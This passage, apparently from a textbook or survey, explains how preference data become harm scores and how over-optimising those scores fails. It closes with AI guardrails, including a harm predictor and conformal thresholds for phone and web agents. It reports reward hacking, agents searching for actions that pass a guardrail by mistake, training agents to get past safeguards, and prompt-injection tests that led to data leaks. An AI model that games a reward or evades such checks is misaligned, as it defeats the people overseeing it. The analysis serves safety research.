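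At the best fit, each outcome's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one, since otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. A lower harm score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking outcomes from lowest to highest harm score gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest observed win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for each outcome.

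A Borda count depends on which other outcomes are in the survey. Suppose the council adds a third outcome, in which rationing lasts one day longer, and everyone agrees that it is slightly worse than ordinary rationing.

| Average share judging it less bad | Flood | Rationing | Rationing plus a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 60% | 40% | – |
| Three outcomes | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Three outcomes, if uphill raters lie | 60% | 40% | 50% |

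Ordinary rationing moves from last to first, although no rater has changed her mind. The flood still beats each of the others by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of Borda, which can pass over an option that would win every head-to-head vote. Here the change favours the outcome with less average harm, but only because of what the council added. The last row shows that uphill raters could reverse the change by pretending to find the longer rationing less bad than the shorter.

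Near-copies are common in language-model training, where one answer may appear in many paraphrases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though it requires choosing how to measure similarity.

The pooled order does match the order of average utilities if raters' disagreements have the same pattern for every outcome. The flood example doesn't meet this condition, because everyone rates rationing at 3 but raters disagree about the flood. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons when such differences between raters are hidden.

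Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each outcome. In one version the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater judges a worse than b is

Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

If everyone rates an outcome between 2 and 9, raters will split 60/40 when comparing it with the flood. A single score for the flood can't produce the same split across that whole range, but a wide distribution of scores roughly can, so the model can flag the flood as controversial.

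Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which in the training data. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted distribution did so 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. A harm score would instead use the high end of the distribution, where the lower town's ratings are. This protects minorities, but it also gives a few careless or hostile raters a great deal of influence.

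### How much pooling can lose

*Distortion* measures the damage in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each rater follows her own Bradley–Terry model. A number β says how consistently people choose the option they prefer. If each rater answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

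(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many outcomes. This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 10, so more consistent raters make the worst case worse.

The proof uses an example in which comparisons can't identify the best outcome. With β at 10, suppose 16.5 per cent of people assign a utility of 1 to outcome a and 0 to every other outcome, while the rest assign 0 to a and 0.04 to every other outcome. Every comparison then splits evenly, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. Outcome a has almost five times the average utility of any other, but a method that uses only these comparisons can do no better than guess which outcome is best.

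One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the minimum distortion. It chooses a lottery over outcomes that no other lottery would beat in a majority vote, on average. The pooled fit does worse. Gölz and colleagues could show only that its distortion grows no faster than β², but Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that it is at most twice the minimum. They proved the same limit for *Copeland's rule*, which ranks outcomes by how many majority votes they win. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers in effect apply Copeland's rule whenever they replace several raters' answers with the majority answer before fitting.

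These limits assume the developer can choose any outcome. Developers usually keep a language model close to its earlier behaviour, and under that restriction the pooled fit's distortion can grow exponentially with β, but the Nash method's guarantee still holds.

None of this limits the ratio of harms. If the best plan has an average utility of 0.98, a distortion of 2 allows the choice of a plan with an average utility of 0.49. If harm is measured as the shortfall from 1, the best plan's harm is 0.02 and the chosen plan's is 0.51, about 25 times as much.

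### Getting the strength of preference back

Other methods try to recover average utility by making stronger assumptions or asking raters for more information. Aouad and colleagues' *sign estimator* assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, the majority always prefers the option with higher average utility, so the estimator fits scores that agree with as many answers as possible and ignores the size of each majority. With unlimited data, this ranks the options correctly by average utility.

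The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, whose preferences a language model had inferred from real survey answers. It ranked 8 per cent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 12 per cent for the standard fit. This is encouraging because the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. But the flood example violates the assumption badly, and there the sign estimator would choose the flood, as the majority does. We wouldn't rely on symmetry when a minority faces severe harm, because a harm score matters most in those cases.

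Response times can also indicate how strongly raters prefer one option to another. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and reaches it sooner when the preference is stronger. If everyone has the same threshold, the method's estimate converges on the average difference in utility, even when each anonymous rater answers only once. In tests on artificial data and on real choices between earlier and later payments, the estimate kept improving with more data, while a method using choices alone converged on a biased one.

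People also answer quickly when a question is easy, which is the method's weak point for scoring harm. They would answer the earlier question about the stubbed toe instantly, and the method would count that speed as a strong preference.

Asking each rater more than one question may work better. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under some conditions on how utilities depend on the options' features. A survey can also ask for ratings directly, but people can exaggerate. For example, if uphill raters exaggerated by rating the flood's harm 0 and rationing's harm 10, the average would be 3.6 for the flood and 7.2 for rationing, so the flood would be scored as less harmful.

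### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some of these difficulties affect every rule that works from rankings alone. Suppose there are at least three outcomes and at least two raters. No rule can turn any set of individual rankings into one complete, transitive group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone thinks x is worse than y, the group ranking agrees.
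- *Independence*: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- *No dictator*: no one person's ranking always decides the result.

Every practical method of combining raters' rankings gives up some desirable property. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If one rater ranks three outcomes a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

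| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit, or Copeland's rule | Independence, as with the extra day of rationing |
| Nash learning | A group ranking, since it produces a lottery |
| Sign estimator | Covering every possible set of preferences |
| Averaged ratings, or choices with response times | Using only rankings |
| Separate scores for each group | A single ranking for everyone |
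| Adopting one expert's scores | The ban on dictators |

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can also violate unanimity. If it calculates the reward as a weighted sum of features, it can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the weights that fit best overall may misorder a pair that every rater agrees on.

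Averaging ratings is the most attractive way around the problem because it uses the information needed in the flood example. But it requires one person's 9 to mean the same as another's, and Harsanyi's theorem also leaves that comparison unresolved.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

The council could keep separate scores for the uphill and lower-town raters. The flood would then score 2 for one group and 9 for the other, and the council could choose by the average, by the worse-off group's score or by some other rule. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash method to groups that overlap, such as women and pensioners. If each user's groups are known and the same Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the extended method approaches the minimum distortion for every named group at once. On human ratings of four coffees, its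 average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single lottery.

But this method works by giving different people different things. A chatbot can do that, but the people in a town share the same outcome, such as a flood or rationing, even when they disagree about which is worse.

Another option is to fit a separate score to each rater, rank the council's plans by each score, and count the rankings as votes. Most raters answer too few questions to fit a model to each one alone, so developers assume that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few common patterns and estimate that mixture. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes such scores and voting rules that pick a winner from individual rankings. A vote avoids comparing units of score between people, but it again ignores strength of preference, so the flood wins by 60 to 40.

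Majority votes can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles become likely when there are many outcomes and little agreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. This can't hold in general, because with three outcomes and completely random rankings the chance levels off at about 9 per cent.

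Deliberation before rating might reduce the disagreement. Uphill raters who have heard what a month without a road does to a dialysis patient may no longer rate the flood at 2. Discussion can also help people agree on what the dispute is about, even if they still disagree about the answer. If everyone places the outcomes along the same line and likes each outcome less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes can't produce cycles. The political scientist Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that organised deliberation moved people's rankings closer to this pattern. Deliberation is expensive, though, and confident speakers can sway a group for bad reasons.

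The council should see the spread of ratings, whichever method it uses. An average of 4.8 could mean that everyone finds the flood moderately bad or that two groups disagree completely, and the council might reasonably treat these cases differently.

### How much people agree about harm

People agree more about the order of harms than about their size, as the disability surveys showed. About 60,000 Americans rated offences in 1977 for the National Survey of Crime Severity. Different groups largely agreed on the order, but victims of crime gave higher scores than other people. This matters if most raters have never suffered the harm they are judging.

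The Moral Machine, published by Edmond Awad and colleagues in *Nature* in 2018, is the largest study of disagreement about whom to harm. Visitors to its website saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. People from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million of these decisions. On average, they strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

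Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the strength of nine such preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The clusters are based on national averages, and people within a country may differ more than the averages do.

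Critics object that the visitors chose to take part and were mostly young, educated men. The forced choice is also a problem, as it was in the kidney surveys. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that the car should treat both groups equally, most wanted it to ignore differences such as sex and social status. The original study also measured preferences by how often people chose each option, so its results, like those of a pooled fit, don't distinguish a view that many people hold weakly from one that fewer hold strongly.

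Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what a self-driving car should do. German government guidelines from 2017 forbid choosing victims by age, and a popular preference for sparing the young doesn't show that the guidelines are wrong.

### Whether preferences are the right source

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, an objection that applies to every method in this section. People construct many of their preferences from values and reasons, and a ranking leaves those reasons out. Some values may also be impossible to weigh on one scale. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards agreed on by the people affected and suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant or doctor.

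Older philosophical objections concern particular kinds of preference. Some preferences are *adaptive*, meaning that people stop minding what they can't change. If people in the lower town got so used to flooding that they rated a flood at 4, the average would fall to 2.8 and the council would flood them again. Other preferences are ill-informed, like those of uphill raters who have never thought about dialysis. Others are malicious. If uphill raters enjoyed their neighbours' misery, an average would count that pleasure in the flood's favour.

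One reply is to use the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Harsanyi held this view and also excluded preferences based on malice or envy. The philosopher Robert Goodin called such filtering "laundering" preferences. It handles the easy cases well. Nobody should object if the council tells raters about the dialysis patients or leaves out a sadist's pleasure.

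In hard cases, someone has to make judgements that the preferences don't settle, such as whether the lower town's rating of 4 shows resignation or real resilience, or whether an uphill resident who thinks the lower town deserves its floods is malicious or has a view about fairness. Idealised preferences also can't be observed, so the analyst has to predict what people would say, and can easily predict that they would share the analyst's own views.

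Setting standards for a role doesn't avoid the problem either, because people have to agree on the standards too. Halpern and colleagues make this point about the written principles that some developers use to train language models. Standards may still be progress, because people who would never agree about the flood might agree that the council must hear from the people it would cut off.

We would treat preference data as evidence about harm, but not as conclusive evidence. The council can remove malicious ratings and correct those based on clear factual mistakes, then publish the ratings before and after each change. To check for adaptive preferences, it can ask lower-town residents to rate a flood in a town that has never had one and see whether they still rate it 4.

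## Acting on a score that may be wrong

Checking and correcting the ratings removes some of the errors from a harm score, but never all of them. Choosing the plan with the lowest score makes the remaining errors matter more. A plan may score lowest because it does little harm, or because the score leaves out some of its harm. The more plans the council compares, the more likely it is that the chosen plan scored lowest partly because of an error.

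### Why the lowest score is usually too low

When the council picks the plan with the lowest score, that score will tend to understate the plan's harm, even if each plan's score is unbiased. Suppose 100 plans would each take 40 healthy years from the town, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 years. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest score will typically be about 15. With ten plans, the lowest error is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest score will typically be about 25.

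Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If three options are equally good, the chosen one looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the figure is 0.54, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper had understated the last two as 0.22 and 0.05.

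The usual remedy is to move each score towards the average:

corrected score = μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here y is the plan's score, s is the standard deviation of its error, and μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of true harm across plans. Suppose μ is 40 and τ is 10. A new plan scores 20 with s = 15, and a well-studied plan scores 25 with s = 5. The new plan's b is 0.31, so its corrected score is 34. The well-studied plan's b is 0.8, so its corrected score is 28, which makes it the better choice after correction.

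If every score has the same size of error, the correction doesn't change the order of the plans. It still matters when the council compares the winner with a plan whose harm it already knows. In the example of 100 equal plans, the winner's score of 15 looks better than another plan's known harm of 31 years. But τ is zero there, so the winner's corrected score is 40 and the known plan is better. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same formula to a series of changes to an AI system's prompts. The winning changes had a combined measured gain of 29.4 per cent, which was too optimistic because the noise in the measurements was larger than the real differences between the changes.

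The formula fails if its assumptions are wrong. Someone has to estimate μ, τ and s, and a council that thinks its errors are half their true size will correct too little. Plans may also share an error. If the score leaves out long-term illness, μ is too low as well, and moving scores towards it can't restore the missing harm. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that allows any dependence between the measurements of different options. This helps with correlated noise, but not with a harm that every measurement misses. The correction also assumes that the plans existed before anyone scored them, whereas a system that searches for plans with low scores will find the ones with unusually large errors.

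### What happens when a system searches for good scores

The simplest search is *best-of-N* selection. A language model writes N answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest reward or lowest harm score.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the best-known experiment on this in 2022. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve

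d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the language model usually writes. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same decline appears when developers train the language model on the reward instead of selecting from its answers.

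Whether a search must eventually fail depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The score is the quality plus an error of typical size 1. This table gives the odds that a high-scoring answer is good.

| Distribution of the errors | Answer scores 10 | Answer scores 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13,000 to 1 | More than 10^43 to 1 |
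| Laplace (large errors are more common) | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (very large errors are more common still) | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

With normal errors, a very high score is excellent evidence of quality. With errors from a t distribution, which is *heavy-tailed*, it is mostly evidence of a very large error, and the search does no better than picking at random. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for best-of-N. It also shows that normal errors can mislead too if they are larger for bad answers. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones, an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly bad. Harm scores could easily have this problem, since learned scores are least reliable for catastrophes.

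Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence during training. In 2024 Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that this may not work if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a trillion has an error of a million points. A model that gives such answers once in a thousand replies raises its average score by 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise through errors alone would require a divergence of 500,000, which any penalty would prevent. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so they proved that this failure could happen but did not observe it.

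Gui and colleagues searched real data from 2024 for declines, using 13 learned reward models, five kinds of task, and 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in computer programming. With the reward model Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Choosing with Nemotron-340B, a much larger model, lowered it by 7.6 points. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to maths problems, none of four reward models showed a significant decline when they scored the question and answer together.

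Over-optimisation therefore isn't inevitable at this scale. But all these tasks have answers that a program can check, and 256 is a small search compared with training. Their formula for the average quality of the selected answer shows why a small test can mislead:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Q(u) is the average true quality of answers whose score is at quantile u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. When N is 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1 per cent of answers, which hardly affect an ordinary accuracy test. In one simulation, the search made results worse even though the score had a rank accuracy of 83 per cent. On the real data, however, rank accuracy was a better warning sign than the theory alone suggests. It predicted which combinations would benefit from a smaller N almost as well as a test of the top answers did (0.972 against 0.983, where 1 is perfect and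 0.5 is chance).

Newer reward models have not removed the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. On validation tests, these models beat ones that answer directly, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained a language model against them. Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows over-optimisation, but it helps less each time. A council that uses a system to generate plans should therefore limit the number of plans and have people judge the best-scoring ones without seeing the scores.

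### Four rules for choosing a plan

The council can also choose a rule that depends less on exact scores. Suppose it uses the 2013 weight, so plans A, B and C each lose 40 healthy years and plan D loses 49. Suppose the plans also bring benefits worth 60, 70, 90 and 100 healthy years, respectively.

| Rule | Result | What it needs from the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the lowest harm score | A, B and C tie | Meaningful gaps between outcomes |
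| Choose the largest benefit minus harm | D, with 51 against C's 50 | The same unit for harm and benefit |
| Forbid any plan that loses more than 45 years | D is out | A fixed zero and unit |
| Ask a person if rival scores choose different plans | With the 2010 and 2013 weights, a person decides | Only each score's ranking of the plans |

Minimising the score ignores a plan's benefits, so if doing nothing were a harmless option, the council would always choose it. Weighing harm against benefit avoids this, but the result can depend on small differences. If harm counts double, as in the harm-penalised utility with λ = 1, plan C has the highest utility, at 10, and plan D has 2.

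A cap is easy to explain and enforce, and it prevents a large benefit from justifying an unacceptable harm. It doesn't rank the plans it permits. Errors near the limit also matter, because they can change whether a plan passes. Plan D, for example, loses only 31 years under the 2010 weight and would pass. A system that searches for beneficial plans scored under the cap will tend to find plans whose actual harm exceeds it.

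The council can instead cap the probability of a defined event. If the event is "more than 100 residents die" and the limit is 1 in 10,000, only plan C breaks the limit. Nobody has to decide how many years of illness are as bad as a death. But the result depends heavily on how the event is defined. If it is "at least one resident dies" and the limit is 1 per cent, plans A and B break the limit and plan C passes. The rule also treats 101 deaths and 1,000 deaths as the same event.

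Asking a person depends least on the scale of the scores. It works only if someone is available who knows more than the scores capture, and if the scores disagree when they are wrong. If two scores both leave out relapses, they will agree about plan D, so nobody will be asked.

### A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out a probability cap in detail. The cap is part of Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025. The design centres on a *Predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the vaccine is safe" and "a newspaper wrote that the vaccine is safe" are different statements. The system is meant to predict what will happen without preferring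 any outcome.

People write a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as "the system has reduced people's ability to shut it down". Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases it and if the system withholds it. The guardrail then calculates

Δ = max{0, logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)}

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)], and withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. The same calculation can block an action that an AI agent proposes.

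The guardrail therefore uses abstention as the baseline and counts only the harm that releasing the answer would add. Because Δ uses log-odds, it depends more on how many times more likely the answer makes H than on how many percentage points the answer adds to H's probability.

| P(H) if withheld | P(H) if released | Increase | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 2.3 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.81 |
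| 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0.85 |

With α at 1, the guardrail blocks only the first answer, though the other two add more than 100 times as much expected harm. Log-odds suit catastrophes that are very unlikely unless the system contributes to them, the cases Bengio and colleagues have in mind. For more common harms, we would add a limit on the increase in probability itself.

The Predictor can also allow for several meanings of H. Suppose H is "many residents come to serious harm", and the Predictor gives an 80 per cent chance that this means only deaths and a 20 per cent chance that it also includes lasting illness. If the probability of H is 0.01 per cent on the narrow reading and 5 per cent on the broad one, the overall probability is about 1 per cent. That is about a hundred times the estimate from the narrow reading alone, even though the broad reading is less likely. The estimate would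 still leave out any harm that fits no reading of the words.

### What the guardrail's theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem concerns the Predictor, which could itself turn out to be dangerous if it consistently underestimated harm. It states that at any point in training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we group all the Predictors that training might start from by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number in practice, and their paper gives requirements for the design, not a working system.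 Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the training data, so it doesn't rule out hazards that the data don't reveal. A limit on each answer also doesn't guarantee a limit on their combined effect. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of H and the additions accumulate, odds of one in a million rise about 22,000-fold, to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the total stays acceptable.

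People still have to choose H, the threshold α and the total risk they will accept. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that H doesn't need to be perfect in their design, because it affects only the guardrail and nothing trains the Predictor to get around it. This is an advantage over a reward model, but a weaker one if someone connects the Predictor to an agent that tries thousands of actions until one passes, because the search will again select actions that pass by mistake.

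The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying from an infection, and a drug would cure it but has a 1 per cent chance of killing her. If H is "the patient dies", the drug lowers the probability of H and the guardrail allows it. If H is "a treatment kills the patient", withholding the drug makes H impossible, so the guardrail blocks the drug and she stays infected. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a safe default action. Someone has to choose that default, and in an emergency there may be no safe option. In the patient's case, the best solution is to define H so that it includes harm from doing nothing.

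### Setting the threshold from data

*Conformal risk control* sets a threshold from labelled examples instead of leaving it to judgement. Suppose a safeguard gives each action a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. We take n past actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and choose the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of harmful actions let through) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the share of harm we will accept. With 999 examples and α at 1 per cent, the threshold can let nine harmful actions through. If new actions come from the same source as the examples, the chance that the next one is harmful and gets through is at most 1 per cent, averaged over the examples we might have drawn. The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poor, because the method uses only their order. Poor scores just make the safeguard block more harmless actions.

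*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that operate a phone. When the safeguard blocks an action, another model explains the risk and recommends asking the user to confirm, reconsidering the action or stopping. Feng and colleagues say a 1 per cent budget means that at most 1 per cent of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides the harmful actions the safeguard lets through by all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the safeguard lets through 200, ten of them harmful, the harmful actions are 1 per cent of those proposed but 5 per cent of those carried out.

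CORA was tested on 150 phone tasks designed to involve harm, separate from the calibration data. It was much better than the alternatives at intervening when it should, with an F1 of 85 compared with 40 for AutoGLM, an agent without the safeguard. However, its harm rate was no lower, at 4.4 per cent against AutoGLM's 3.6. A valid threshold limits average harm on cases like the calibration examples, but guarantees little on a set of unusually dangerous ones.

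*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can also cause serious harm when only a small share of its actions are harmful. An agent might read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and later email the note to a stranger. If it takes 20 actions and only the email is harmful, 5 per cent of its actions are harmful. Half of all such runs could end in a leak without any run exceeding a 5 per cent limit on harmful actions.

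Yu and colleagues showed this on 984 recorded runs from each of two language models, in a test where web pages and messages may contain hostile instructions. When they calibrated the threshold on the rate per action, that rate stayed within budget. But in three of the four settings they report, harm occurred in 13.3, 13.3 and 22.5 per cent of runs, the same as with no safeguard. They then calibrated on whole runs, counting a run as harmful if any listed harm occurred before the safeguard stopped it. This kept the average share of harmful runs within budget, though under the strictest budgets the safeguard stopped nearly every run.

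The safeguard also needs access to enough of the run to distinguish a leak from an innocent email. If it can't distinguish them, half of the runs would leak data, and the budget allows leaks in at most 10 per cent of runs, it has to block at least 80 per cent of the innocent emails too.

Calibrating on whole runs still controls only an average, so a particular batch can exceed the budget. With n labelled runs, the budget also can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires 999,999 labelled runs. No council could set a limit on plan C's disaster this way. The guarantee no longer holds if new cases stop resembling the examples, which is likely if developers train an agent to get its actions past the safeguard.

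### Using several scores at once

If several scores estimate the same quantity, averaging them reduces the errors they don't share. Averaging four equally good scores with independent errors halves the error, so the highest-scoring of 100 equally good plans looks better than it is by only 1.25 standard deviations of a single score's error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends using groups of reward models for this reason. The gain is smaller in practice because reward models trained on similar data make similar errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such groups reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it.

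Averaging scores is harder when they are based on different views of harm. For example, one adviser might count healthy years lost, while another squares the number of deaths because she especially fears disasters.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost | 40 | 40 | 40 | 49 |
| Expected squared deaths | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |

If we add the rows, plan A has the lowest score, 41. If we count one squared death as 100 lost healthy years, plan D has the lowest, 49, and A gets 140. The choice changes from A to D when a squared death counts as nine lost healthy years, but we can't learn the right value from either score.

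In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss this problem for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. They think that person should average the theories' scores for each option, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true, but only if the theories share a unit. If the theories don't, they suggest rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance. If a theory only ranks the options, they suggest a Borda count.

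Rescaling treats the theories equally, but the result can depend on which plans the analyst includes. Suppose plan A is unavailable and both advisers get equal weight. If the analyst rescales the scores of plans B, C and D, plan B wins easily. If she leaves out plan C, which nobody would choose, B and D tie exactly. When plan C is included, its score of 1,000 squared deaths makes the scale so long that the difference between scores of 2 and 0 is negligible.

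Choosing the plan whose worst score is least bad, which seems more cautious, still requires the scores to share a unit and a zero. Without both, we can't say whether 49 healthy years or two squared deaths is the worse result.

A veto needs neither, because each score has its own limit. If the limits are 45 healthy years and ten squared deaths, plan D fails the first and plan C fails the second, which leaves A and B. Lowering the limit on squared deaths to 0.5 would rule out every plan, so the council would need a default. Each added veto also increases false alarms. If ten scores each wrongly block 5 per cent of safe plans, independently of one another, together they block 40 per cent.

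We would average only scores that estimate the same quantity in the same unit, and give a veto only to scores that measure a disaster the council has defined in advance. When the remaining scores disagree, the council should see which plan each score ranks first and why. Here, it would see that plan D loses nine more healthy years than plan A but saves a named resident's life. That trade-off is easier to judge than any rate for converting squared deaths into years.
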